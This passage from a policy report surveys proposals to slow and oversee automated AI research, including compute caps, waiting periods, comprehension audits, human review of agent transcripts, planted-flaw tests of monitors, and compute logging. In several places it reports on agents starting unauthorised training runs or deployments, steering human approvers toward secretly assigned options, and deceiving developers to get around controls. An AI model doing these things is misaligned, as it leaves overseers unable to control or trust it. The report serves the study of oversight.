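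The Greenblatt formula, which weights labour at 0.55 and compute at 0.45, gives a rough estimate of the effect. Going from 66% to 15% leaves the company with 4.4 times less compute for this research. If it kept the same amount of human and AI labour, software progress would run at about half its earlier speed (4.4^−0.45 ≈ 0.51). If AI agents did all the research and the cap also covered the chips they run on, progress would fall to about 23% of its earlier speed.

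A percentage cap loosens as a company buys more chips. If its total computing power triples every year, as Kwa estimates, 15% of the new total after one year equals 45% of the old one. After about 16 months, the company would have as much computing power for capabilities research as it had before the cap. A fixed limit would not loosen this way. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) suggests a fixed limit of 10% of what companies spend on computing at the end of 2026, or even zero.

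### How much time each restriction buys

The AI Futures Project estimates delays to two milestones: AI that fully automates AI research at the level of the best human researchers, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock estimated the delay to superintelligence using the group's takeoff model, which simulates how AI progress might speed up.

| Restriction | Source | Full automation of AI research | Nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
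|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day wait | Lifland | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | – |
| 60-day wait | Gould and Bostock | – | – | 126 days |
| 14-day wait | Lifland | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | – |
| 14-day wait | Gould and Bostock | – | – | 37 days |

For a 15% cap starting in January 2027, Larsen and Dean estimate a delay of about a year to an intelligence explosion.

Lifland's figures are medians from wide ranges. The estimate for the longer wait assumes it starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls generous. The 14-day estimate assumes the company keeps waiting throughout the period of rapid progress. Amodei's wording covers only significantly better models, so the true delays could be shorter.

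Gould and Bostock's results agree fairly well with Lifland's, but this is weak confirmation because both come from the AI Futures Project's modelling. The group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that AI able to replace a company's whole research staff will probably arrive in 2027. That forecast relies heavily on METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed.

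Changing one assumption can shift such forecasts by much more than any of these waits would. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, adapted the group's model to separate the skill of judging which small experiments will work at full scale from that of judging whether a better score will make an AI model more useful in practice. If AI improves at both equally fast, the adapted model predicts AI that can do nearly all white-collar work in June 2027. If the second skill improves at a sixth of that rate, because it is harder to test, the prediction moves to February 2029. Nobody can therefore say with confidence what date a two-month delay would be measured from, though this does not mean that the estimated delays are wrong by 20 months.

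Amodei argues that an extra year or two before critical abilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that the waiting period would not provide that much time. Only the compute cap comes close to providing it on these estimates. But Larsen and Dean think even a year would probably be too little to prevent AI from taking over, and they would use that year to set up stronger rules.

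A cap takes chips away from research on its first day, while a delay matters most once models are improving quickly. elifland and romeo rate caps as about as good as delays, or slightly better, and would ideally combine them. They think the choice is close enough that supporters should push for whichever is more politically feasible.

### Moving chips and researchers to other work

IFP doesn't think automated research justifies such limits yet. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, to write guidelines before anyone needs them, with input from AI companies, chipmakers and outside evaluators. The guidelines would set thresholds for unacceptable risk, identify safer lines of capability research and recommend how to divide resources between capability and safety.

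If a company crossed a threshold, officials would consider moving computing power and researchers away from automated AI research. IFP mostly discusses using incentives, rather than orders, to do this. Some resources would go to serving customers and building applications like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, and the rest to safety research and defences against misuse, such as better cybersecurity. The guidelines would also cover how companies could stay commercially viable during the change.

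IFP wants policies of this kind to be worthwhile even if the risks prove small. They should also:

- target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible;
- avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
- avoid creating a regulator that someone could easily misuse.

The AI Futures Project's cap would help existing AI spread, since customers would get more computing power. Anthropic's voluntary wait puts the company at a disadvantage, because its competitors don't have to wait. IFP doesn't specify a threshold or how much computing power to move, so its plan is hard to compare with the other two. IFP says progress under its plan could still be much faster than today.

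Both IFP and the AI Futures Project assume that extra computing power for safety should come from capabilities research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether it should come from customers instead. In Gan's economic model, taking chips from research gives safety researchers more time before each new ability arrives, but also delays the better services that stronger models would bring. Taking chips from customers reduces their service now but does not change when new abilities arrive. The more customers stand to gain once the company reaches the frontier, the stronger the case for taking the chips from them and letting research continue.

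In one of Gan's scenarios, the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%. Taking computing power from customers, mostly early on, reduces it to 51%, and the best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research lowered it by at most one more percentage point. This result favours Amodei's view that a company can make AI much safer without stopping. However, both the 75% and the rate at which safety research reduces danger are assumptions. The model also sets a deadline for every new ability, so it provides little evidence about what a long slowdown would achieve.

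### Small upgrades and new labels

A company could avoid Amodei's waiting period by improving its model in small steps. If "significantly greater" meant 20% better on some agreed measure, it could make a series of 5% upgrades and compare each with the one before. Fifteen upgrades would make the model about twice as good without triggering the wait.

annawang's terms prevent this by comparing each version with the last model that completed its wait. The first three upgrades would come to about 16% and the fourth to about 22%, so the fourth would have to wait. Officials would still need a reliable measure of ability. They could avoid that problem by using dates. In August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggested that companies use only models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. Each small upgrade would then have its own nine-month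 wait. But neither approach would cover better tools for an old model, because its weights, hash and date would all stay the same.

Safety research can also make models more capable. If researchers use a new model to find out why an agent ignores instructions, the fix might make the next agent both safer and more useful. Anthropic's waiting period depends on what the research is "aimed at", so the company could allow this project from the first day. Amodei's proposed law would forbid using the model to "enhance the capabilities" of future models, so it could rule out the same project because of its results.

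The compute cap has the strictest wording. Larsen and Dean count all work with any positive effect on capabilities toward the cap, even if it also improves safety. They concede that this category is hard to define precisely and has many edge cases. The broad definition makes it harder to disguise capabilities research as safety research, but it also makes useful safety projects compete with capabilities projects for the same 15%.

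Another option avoids having to separate safety research from other AI research. Lifland and colleagues suggested that companies spend at least 70% of their computing power on customers and 25% on "transparent" safety work, leaving no more than 5% for everything else. The company would have to publish all the code and results from the safety share, with limited exceptions. Auditors would check whether the company had published the work, not whether it was really about safety. Because competitors could read the results, a company would have little reason to use the safety share to develop a secret advantage. But if a safety project accidentally made models much more capable, every competitor would learn how.

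A company could also relabel research as product work. For example, it could have a product team run thousands of coding sessions to improve a tool for customers, then train its next model on the records. The cap covers this if the company reports that it used those records for training. In a longer web version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) list mislabelled research and the use of outside computing power among the evasions that worry them most, partly because a company can do both without meaning to deceive anyone. A company at the 15% limit that mislabelled another 5% of its computing power would have a third more for capabilities research than the rule allowed, so auditors would need detailed records of what the chips were doing.

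Relabelling would be an even bigger problem for IFP's plan, because the plan encourages companies to move resources into new applications. A better coding agent is a commercial product, but the company's own researchers can also use it to build the next model. CAISI would have to specify in its guidelines whether work on that agent counted as moving away from automated research or continuing it.

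### The dispute over safety cases

In his fifth principle for legislation, Amodei favours blocking the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds if safety and security have not improved to match. This relies on the kind of judgement made in a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The AI Futures Project supports giving the government the power to block such models, but objects to relying on it to control the pace of AI.

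Westover sets out the group's objections to relying on a test of whether a model is safe to deploy. Such a test doesn't cover everything dangerous that a company does. Thieves might steal a powerful training method before the company has built any model that would fail the test. The test could also come too late. Westover compares waiting for it to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, when the brakes might be weaker than the driver thought. Other companies and countries may also doubt a promise to stop later, whereas a company that slows down now shows that it will accept the disadvantages of doing so.

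The most serious objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on judgement, under heavy pressure to let development continue. Westover expects that they would often approve dangerous models, and that companies would carry on as before but with official approval. Vague standards could also let auditors favour some companies. Or auditors might be too strict and delay safe models, which would postpone their benefits and could let an adversary get ahead.

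Caps and waiting periods don't require these judgements because they apply regardless of how dangerous a particular model is. A company with excellent safeguards would wait as long as one with none, and improving them wouldn't shorten the wait. A safety test gives companies a reason to improve their safeguards. The AI Futures Project made this argument itself in August, when Lifland and colleagues called a limit on risk, enforced by independent assessors, their best guess at the ideal system. Under such a limit, a company might choose a less efficient training method because it was safer.

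They suggested, as an example, a ceiling of 1% existential risk per company per month. A company that used its full allowance every month would run about an 11% risk over a year (1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 0.11). That seems very high for an ideal system, and assessors would struggle to tell a 1% risk from a 3% one. The group said in August that this option would need more preparation than the others. Its disagreement with Amodei is therefore mostly about whether anyone can assess the risks well enough yet.

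For now, Westover prefers rules that require less judgement. Besides limits on research spending, these include a ban on doing AI research with models less than six months old, or with any model made after January 2026. Either ban would be much stricter than Amodei's wait. Lifland goes further and says it would be best to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while seeking an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely.

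### What politicians might accept

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, the policy writer Anton Leicht (2026) divides ways to slow AI into input limits, safety gates and speed limits, and would eventually combine all three in sequence. The AI Futures Project's cap is an input limit, and a required safety case is a safety gate. Leicht's speed limits restrict how much progress can happen in a given time, unlike Amodei's waiting period.

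Leicht says input limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to. Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might move more of its computing power from research to serving customers. Leicht sees similar thinking in Trump adviser David Sacks's scepticism about RSI. A company can earn money from the chips it moves, so even people with little interest in safety rules can support the change. Leicht's main objection is that companies could easily game the limits.

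Safety gates have narrower appeal. Leicht points out that people can oppose detailed safety requirements and still want AI to develop more slowly, so that security teams and other institutions have time to adapt. Those people might support a compute cap or a waiting period, but a safety gate would require them to accept the kind of standard they oppose.

A legal limit on how fast models can improve could attract people who worry about recursive self-improvement but can't agree on how to define it. Leicht argues that such a limit would in effect ban the most extreme form of self-improvement. It would also restrict the fastest company first, so slower competitors would lose little by supporting it. But officials would need a measure of progress that companies accept, and METR's estimate for Anthropic was very uncertain.

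Leicht expects politicians to try to slow AI soon, whether or not anyone has worked out a good way to do it. Without one, they might shut down a company or two, ban new models or order companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. Leicht thinks even people who want rapid progress have a reason to help design a milder limit, because a sudden crackdown could end with the government deciding who may build and use AI.

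## Can the law require people to understand and approve the research?

A company can obey a compute cap or a waiting period and still let AI agents run all the research that the rules allow. Some proposals would instead require people to stay in charge of the research, regardless of what the model can do or how fast it improves. It is hard to decide how much a person must know about the research for their approval to be meaningful.

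### A red line without a definition

In March 2024 an international group of scientists meeting in Beijing proposed, as a red line, that an AI system must not copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". Read literally, this rule is easy to satisfy. A manager who clicks "approve" on a training run that AI agents designed has given explicit approval, and has arguably assisted by providing the chips.

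Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, reported the conclusions of a two-day workshop on how to put the red line into practice. They concede that the criteria for meaningful human approval "remain unclear" and do not define it. Their first recommendation, which comes closest to a definition, is that developers should thoroughly understand the "safety-critical details" of how they train, test and assure the safety of their systems, even when agents do the work. This takes more than knowing the facts, since an engineer may know that a filter removed 2% of the training data without knowing what it removed or what it would miss. Developers should also not rely on AI to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust it.

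The second recommendation is to build tools that detect agents misusing large amounts of computing power, for example by starting training runs that nobody authorised. Developers should have both measures in place by the time agents automate most internal research and engineering. Clymer and colleagues say a company has reached that point when it would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half of its engineers and researchers. If output is proportional to staff, a company passes this point once agents more than double its output. Anthropic may already have passed it, if its research staff were even roughly right about their fourfold gain.

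The other two recommendations concern a higher threshold, at which agents could quickly gain catastrophic abilities with little human help. Before then, developers should be ready to tell their governments promptly about catastrophic risks from AI-accelerated research, and should protect their software from theft by people or AI systems.

Clymer and colleagues call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", and lawmakers could not copy the recommendations into a statute unchanged. An inspector could not tell whether an engineer's understanding was thorough. The EU's AI Act has a similar gap. It requires developers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the systems' abilities and limits, but does not clearly specify how much understanding is enough.

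### An oral examination for researchers

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Ronald Bodkin, Bahrad Sokhansanj and Gillian Hadfield propose a test of understanding that resembles a thesis defence. Auditors follow a company's research and select a "contribution", such as a completed experiment or a change to the training method. Preferably, the auditors are outsiders who work inside the company for months. One contribution may involve hundreds of agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is accountable for all of it, however much the agents did.

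The auditors choose some contributions at random and others because of warning signs, such as a team producing much more code while its reviewers comment less. They study the code, design and results before telling the team that its work was chosen, then meet the team soon enough that nobody has time to learn the material from scratch. Biology's review boards assess a plan before the experiment, whereas these auditors question people about work those people have already accepted.

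The team's managers propose who should attend, and the auditors can call in anyone else who had a material role. For perhaps 90 minutes, the auditors ask what the contribution does, why the team built it that way and how it can fail. Staff may use AI tools to find and display files, but not to analyse the work or produce answers. They must also say if they learned something only after finishing the work.

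No one person has to know everything, but at least one person must be able to answer on each important aspect. The required depth varies:

- **Deep understanding:** the design, how the code behaves, and the process the team followed.
- **Good familiarity:** the main findings and the analysis of the results.
- **Limited understanding:** why the model itself behaves as it does, which researchers often cannot explain.

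Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with two invented cases. In one, a team has built a system that tests many versions of a model and automatically passes the best one to other teams. Agents wrote about 70% of the code. The team lead explains the design well, then says that the system excludes any test run that stops early. A colleague opens the code and finds that the system instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. Nobody in the room knows whether that has happened. The team fails, even though someone had reviewed every change.

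In the other case, an engineer reran a test after an odd result and reported the second score without finding out what had gone wrong. That was poor science, but the engineer can list the likely causes and explain the decision to move on, so the team passes. An audit that failed people for every mistake would give them a reason to hide mistakes, and it would no longer measure understanding.

### What a failed audit stops

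If the team fails, the contributors stop developing the contribution, and the company pauses the release of any system that depends on it, including release for internal use. The pause ends when the team shows in a follow-up that it has corrected the problem. In the first case, the system could not hand on any more models until the team had found out whether an unfinished run had ever won. If the gap is smaller, the team gets a conditional pass and a deadline for fixing it. If the meeting does not happen in time, the contribution goes on hold as if the team had failed.

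A team can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in place while the board decides. A unit that fails repeatedly, or fails on a critical system, loses its authority to release anything. It must also withdraw the affected releases and add safeguards. Individuals face no discipline for a failed audit.

Under the audit, a company can therefore automate as much research as it wants, but it must stop any part that people can no longer explain. This gives the company a reason to make its agents' work easier to follow.

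Auditors could examine only a sample. If a share f of contributions would fail and the auditors choose n of them at random, then:

chance of finding at least one failure = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If a quarter of the contributions would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of catching at least one. If only 5% would fail, 17 audits have a 58% chance, and it would take 90 to reach 99%. Random audits are therefore good at detecting a widespread loss of understanding, but they could easily miss a single team that had lost track of its agents. To find such a team, auditors would depend on the warning signs.

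No frontier company has tried these audits, so it is also unclear whether auditors can score understanding reliably. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a three-month pilot of at least 22 audits, which would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's. Two auditors would grade each meeting separately, and their ratings should agree at least 90% of the time. Agreement would show that the grading rules were clear, but a fluent speaker could still fool both auditors. If the pilot found no gaps in understanding, it could not show whether the staff understood their work or the audit was too weak to detect any.

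Nuclear plant operators and pilots must pass exams to get their licences, and auditors give formal opinions on company accounts. But Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that these fields rest on better-understood principles than frontier AI does, and that auditors who depend on a company for money or access may be reluctant to fail it. The strongest remedy they discuss is a legal requirement for outside audits in which the company cannot choose its auditor.

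### Fifty transcripts a week

Pistillo and colleagues distinguish three parts of research that companies can hand over to AI agents. Execution is doing the work, such as writing the code for a training run. Review is checking that work and watching the agents for harmful behaviour. Decision-making is choosing what to research and authorising major steps, such as starting the run. They judge that companies have handed over most of the execution and much of the review, but that people still make the most important decisions.

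They use Anthropic's figures to estimate how much review people do. The company's AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, which are records of what agents did. That is one or two of every thousand transcripts:

100,000 ÷ 0.002 = 50 million transcripts a week

100,000 ÷ 0.001 = 100 million transcripts a week

People read about 50 of the transcripts, after AI has filtered and summarised the flagged ones. That is one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, and between one in a million and one in two million of all transcripts.

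If a careful reading takes half an hour, reading every flagged transcript would take 50,000 hours a week, or 1,250 people working 40 hours each. Reading all the transcripts would take between 625,000 and 1.25 million people. A law that required people to check everything agents do would in effect ban using agents at this scale.

The figures cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform. They also count only dedicated safety review, not what researchers read of their own agents' work. But a researcher trying to finish a project may not look for the same problems as a safety reviewer.

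Flags could also arrive faster than people can read them. A company that reviewed 50 flags a week would need 100 weeks to clear an incident that produced 5,000. It would presumably find more reviewers in an emergency, but it is unclear whether it could find enough. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report how long they take to flag a problem, start reviewing it and fix it. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. If these times lengthened, the government would have a warning that reviewers could not keep up.

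### Test images for reviewers

When people can check so little, it matters whether they notice the problems that do reach them. The US Transportation Security Administration measures this in airport screeners by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto their live X-ray feeds and recording how often they spot them. Clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the tester knows but the laboratory doesn't, and they face sanctions if they fail to do so.

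Pistillo and colleagues propose the same kind of test for AI companies. A tester would plant flaws in the agents' work, such as a code change with a hidden security hole, and count how many got past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. Suppose the monitors catch 180 of 200 planted flaws, and the reviewers catch 5 of the remaining 20. The overall miss rate is only 7.5%, but the reviewers missed 75% of the flaws that got past the monitors. A regulator would need both numbers, because the overall rate could stay low even if the reviewers caught almost nothing.

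Outside testers have planted failures to test AI monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers. Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not extensively evaluate its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work.

Results from such tests would probably be too favourable, because people look harder when they suspect a test. The tests would also use up scarce attention. If a company replaced 5 of the 50 transcripts that people read each week with planted ones, it would need 20 weeks to collect 100 results, and people would read 10% fewer real transcripts during that time.

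### Decisions that people must make

People cannot read 50 million transcripts a week, but they can make a small number of important decisions. Pistillo and colleagues call these decisions "non-delegable". They do not propose a legal ban on delegating them. They want companies to disclose which decisions they reserve for people, and suggest that a federal body draw up a common list. Their candidates include:

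- approving a costly training run or scaling up an experiment;
- releasing a model, or putting it to use inside the company;
- weakening the oversight of AI agents;
- choosing which version of a model to develop further;
- approving, delaying or pausing work because of a risk assessment;
- retiring or replacing a model.

Companies would also report any case in which an agent made a reserved decision anyway.

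Lawmakers could turn such a list into a requirement more easily than they could define automated research, since an inspector can ask who authorised a particular training run. They would still have to decide how much spending requires approval. If a person had to approve any experiment costing more than $1 million, for example, agents could run a hundred related experiments at $900,000 each without asking anyone. A limit on the total that agents can spend without approval would prevent this.

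The more serious objection is that approval can become a formality. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent had been secretly assigned to favour. They do not report how often people would have chosen those options without the agent, so the size of the effect is unclear. But an agent that selects the options and writes the recommendation has a lot of influence over the person who approves it.

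*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight, and that prolonged use of AI weakens the skills overseers need. In randomised experiments cited by Bodkin and colleagues, using AI impaired programmers' understanding of an unfamiliar software library and their ability to read and debug code. A person who has approved agents' work for two years may therefore be worse at judging it than when they started.

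Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of this in public AI projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Between early 2024 and June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell by 64% for changes that showed signs of AI use and by 54% for other changes. People still formally reviewed roughly 80% of the changes without signs of AI use, about the same share as before. Part of the drop may have occurred because the typical regular contributor submitted 2.8 times as much code, so reviewers may have spread about as many comments as before over more lines. Each line still got less attention, but compliance with a rule that required only a formal review would have barely changed.

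Planted flaws could also test approval. Pistillo and colleagues suggest sending decision-makers some deliberately bad proposals and measuring how many they reject. This would catch a manager who approves everything, but not one who rejects proposals at random. Auditors could expose the random rejections by asking for reasons as part of a comprehension audit. Because a signature shows only who is responsible, a law that reserved certain decisions for people would be much stronger if it required both checks.

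### The rising price of a human step

Human approval costs a company more as the rest of its research speeds up. Suppose a research cycle takes ten days, of which people spend one day reviewing the work and deciding what to do next. AI then speeds up the other nine days:

| Speed of the other work | Cycle with the human day | Cycle without it | Speedup from removing people |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 10 days | 9 days | 1.1 times |
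| 10 times as fast | 1.9 days | 0.9 days | 2.1 times |
| 100 times as fast | 1.09 days | 0.09 days | 12 times |

At first, the company gains little by removing people from the cycle, but by the last row, the human day takes up 92% of the time. Anthropic already reports that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, so a session that never had to wait could finish up to five times as fast.

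A company could reduce the time people spend on review by having agents summarise their work, but people would then be judging the agents' account of it. The company could also argue that AI reviewers had become more reliable than people. Bodkin and colleagues would accept that argument only with a strong safety case, and they point out that even groups trying to fully automate research regard doing so safely as an unsolved problem.

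Requiring a person to spend a day reviewing each research cycle would also limit the speed of research, because no cycle could take less than a day. Unlike Amodei's waiting period, this delay would give someone time to understand the work. It would also be the easiest delay to cut, because a hurried manager could sign after a minute's review and the signature would look the same.

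## How could a regulator check what happens inside a company?

A company can break a limit on automated research without releasing anything. Its research agents can use the same models and machines as its ordinary software work, and the only full record of what they did is on the company's own servers. To find a violation, a regulator could require the company to report how it uses its chips, place people inside the company, take reports from its staff, or measure what the machines do.

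### Accounting for every chip

Larsen and Dean call their system verified compute allocation disclosures. They designed it to support a cap on research compute, but the same records could show whether a company used a new model during a waiting period.

The company logs every job on its chips in GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour). Each entry also includes details such as who ran the job, when, on which type of chip and with which model. For some jobs, it includes the data, the agent's transcript, or a note that the output will go into training. AI and human reviewers then label each job as capabilities work or not. The company publishes the share of computing power in each category, and an independent auditor checks the figures.

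The company also has to convert hours on different chips into a common unit. Suppose it has 100,000 older chips serving customers and 100,000 newer ones, each 2.5 times as powerful, doing capabilities research. Research takes 50% of the chip-hours but 71% of the computing power (250 ÷ 350).

Small labelling errors can greatly distort the figures a company reports. In Larsen and Dean's invented example, 64% of computing power goes to capabilities research and 4% to other research, such as safety. If the company labelled one-sixteenth of its capabilities work as safety research, the reported share for capabilities would fall only to 60%, but the share for other research would double to 8%.

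Larsen and Dean argue that the exact definition of capabilities work matters little, as long as no work classed as something else can make models much more capable. Two borderline jobs show that this condition is hard to meet.

In the first case, engineers improve the software that delivers answers to customers, so that the same chips produce 20% more answers. This looks like product work and uses 0.1% of the company's computing power. But the same software also generates the practice attempts that models learn from in reinforcement learning. If 30% of the company's chips generate these attempts, they can now do work that would previously have taken 36%. Under the strict definition, the auditor should count the job as capabilities work, but this adds only 0.1 percentage points to the published share, so the disclosure misses most of the effect even if the job is labeled correctly.

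In the second case, a safety team trains a program to detect agents that cheat on coding tests, and the company logs this as safety work. Three months later, another team uses the detector to stop rewarding cheating during training, and the next model becomes a better programmer. The company labeled the work honestly, but if the auditor changes the label, the company may find that it broke a cap months earlier. If the auditor instead counts everything that might eventually help capabilities as capabilities work, very little research will qualify as safety work.

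### Jobs that never reach the log

An auditor can check labels by picking GPU-hours from the log at random and examining the jobs behind them. If the company has mislabelled 2% of the hours, 150 picks have about a 95% chance of including at least one mislabelled hour. The auditor still has to recognise the mistake, and sampling the log can't reveal a job that the company left out of it.

To find jobs missing from the log, the auditor has to pick chips at random times and match what they are doing to a log entry. A dishonest company might rent chips through another firm or report busy chips as idle. The invented company reports 7% of its computing power as idle, nearly half of what a 15% research cap would allow. Electricity records could help reveal false idle reports, because busy chips use much more power than idle ones.

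Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* provides outside estimates of the computing power used by five leading developers, which a regulator could use as another check. Some of these developers mainly rent capacity from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), and the cloud companies' bills would give an auditor a second set of records. An auditor would not have such bills for a developer that owns its data centres. Outside estimates might reveal an undeclared data centre, but they would need to be accurate to within a few percent to reveal a hidden 5% of computing power.

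Even a small hidden share of a company's compute could be useful. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute developers needed to invent 36 training improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The results suggest compute caps alone would probably not slow such inventions dramatically. However, the compute used for the more compute-intensive inventions doubled each year, so these should become harder to hide.

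For an honest company, the main burden would be labelling jobs. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at a time in August 2026, and each could start many jobs. The company would also have to protect the log from its own agents. Pistillo and colleagues cite an assessment that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start small unauthorised deployments. If that happened, the company might unknowingly publish false figures.

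The full log would be very valuable to a competitor because it would show which data and models the company used and which experiments it ran. The published shares reveal much less, though competitors could still learn how heavily the company was investing in research. Anthropic wants outside evaluators to monitor the measurements it proposes to publish, including compute allocation.

### Evaluators at the next desk

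An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting such evaluators and asked governments to require the same of other frontier companies. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also supported the idea.

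Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR had started to receive this access. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that the team's six people have company hardware, desks and almost the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis. The company is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

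Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that some bank regulators place inside banks. But a bank supervisor works for the government, has a legal right to see the bank's records, and can start a process that ends in an order to stop a dangerous practice. METR is at Anthropic by invitation, though it can publish its conclusions, which bank supervisors usually can't do.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands of people. AI companies give METR free use of their models, which would otherwise cost it a lot of money. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Gyges argues that financial auditors with similar ties would have to withdraw, and that Anthropic could remove evaluators it disliked.

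The objection about authority is the hardest to answer, because even a fully independent evaluator couldn't force Anthropic to hand over a document or stop a training run. METR's independence is less of a concern, since it has repeatedly criticised Anthropic in public.

### What METR found, and what it could not check

METR ran a pilot from February to March 2026 to assess the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. This suggests that several competitors can accept the same outside evaluator without hiding most of the evidence from the public.

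METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* followed in May. Anthropic had argued, partly from a staff survey, that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that the survey was too small and poorly worded to show much, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. An evaluator who could only read what the company supplied might have been unable to settle the question.

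METR's November reviews show more clearly that access can reveal what nobody could find by reading a public report alone. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration".

For its separate study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, METR saw internal training metrics and learned when each model became available to most employees. That date is useful to a regulator checking a waiting period, because a public release may come months later or not at all.

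But Brinsa notes that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests. If Anthropic had left a project out of its records, METR would probably have learned of it only if someone mentioned it in an interview. Checking Anthropic's compute was also outside the study's scope. The study therefore doesn't show whether embedded evaluators could confirm the figures that a research cap would depend on. METR did most of the work before it had employee-like access, so later studies may be more thorough.

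Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company's heavy redactions made the work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". The contrast with the pilot may be due to the subject, since evidence about why research has sped up often also shows how to speed it up.

A legal right to see everything would let a regulator check what happens inside a company, but the public would still have to trust the regulator's summary. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, considers it premature to talk about "auditing" safety. Companies do not make standard claims that someone could prove false, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape control. Compute disclosures are better suited to auditing because a statement that 15% of chip-hours went to capabilities research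 is at least meant as a specific factual claim.

Secrets can also leak through evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, and in May tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both cases as near misses. A regulator that held training details from every frontier company would be an even more attractive target.

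### Reports from inside the company

Officials can learn from incident reports about problems that a company has noticed. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include cases outside testing in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a greater risk of catastrophe.

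Breaking a limit on automated research would not alone meet that definition. Lawmakers would have to add events such as using a restricted model for research, finding a gap in the compute log, or discovering a training run that nobody authorised. A dishonest company could still fail to report these events. Officials might also receive hundreds of reports about harmless logging errors from an honest company. Some reports could reveal security weaknesses, so officials would have to keep those reports confidential.

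Whistleblowers can report what the company leaves out. IFP recommends that Congress pass laws on incident reporting and whistleblower protection. SB 53 already protects employees who warn of catastrophic danger, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who schedules work on the company's chips might not be protected for reporting research that was running under a customer-service label.

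In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, Weil, Arnold and Bullock recommend protecting people who disclose a risk to public safety even if the company has broken no law or policy of its own. This matters for voluntary promises such as Anthropic's 14-day wait, because breaking one may not be illegal. Federal trade secret law protects people who confidentially give a secret to an official to report a suspected violation of law, so an employee who reports a lawful but dangerous project has less protection. Making the wait a legal duty would help potential whistleblowers as well as regulators.

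Whistleblowing also becomes less dependable as research is automated, because fewer people know about a project. Suppose a hidden project needs 50 engineers, and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it within a year. The chance that at least one reports it is 64%. If agents do most of the work and only five people know about the project, the chance falls to about 10%.

### Checking the machines

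A regulator who doesn't trust the company's log could try to build a separate one using data from the hardware. *Verification of frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the UN's scientific advisers, lists the amount and allocation of computing power among the things inspectors could verify now or soon.

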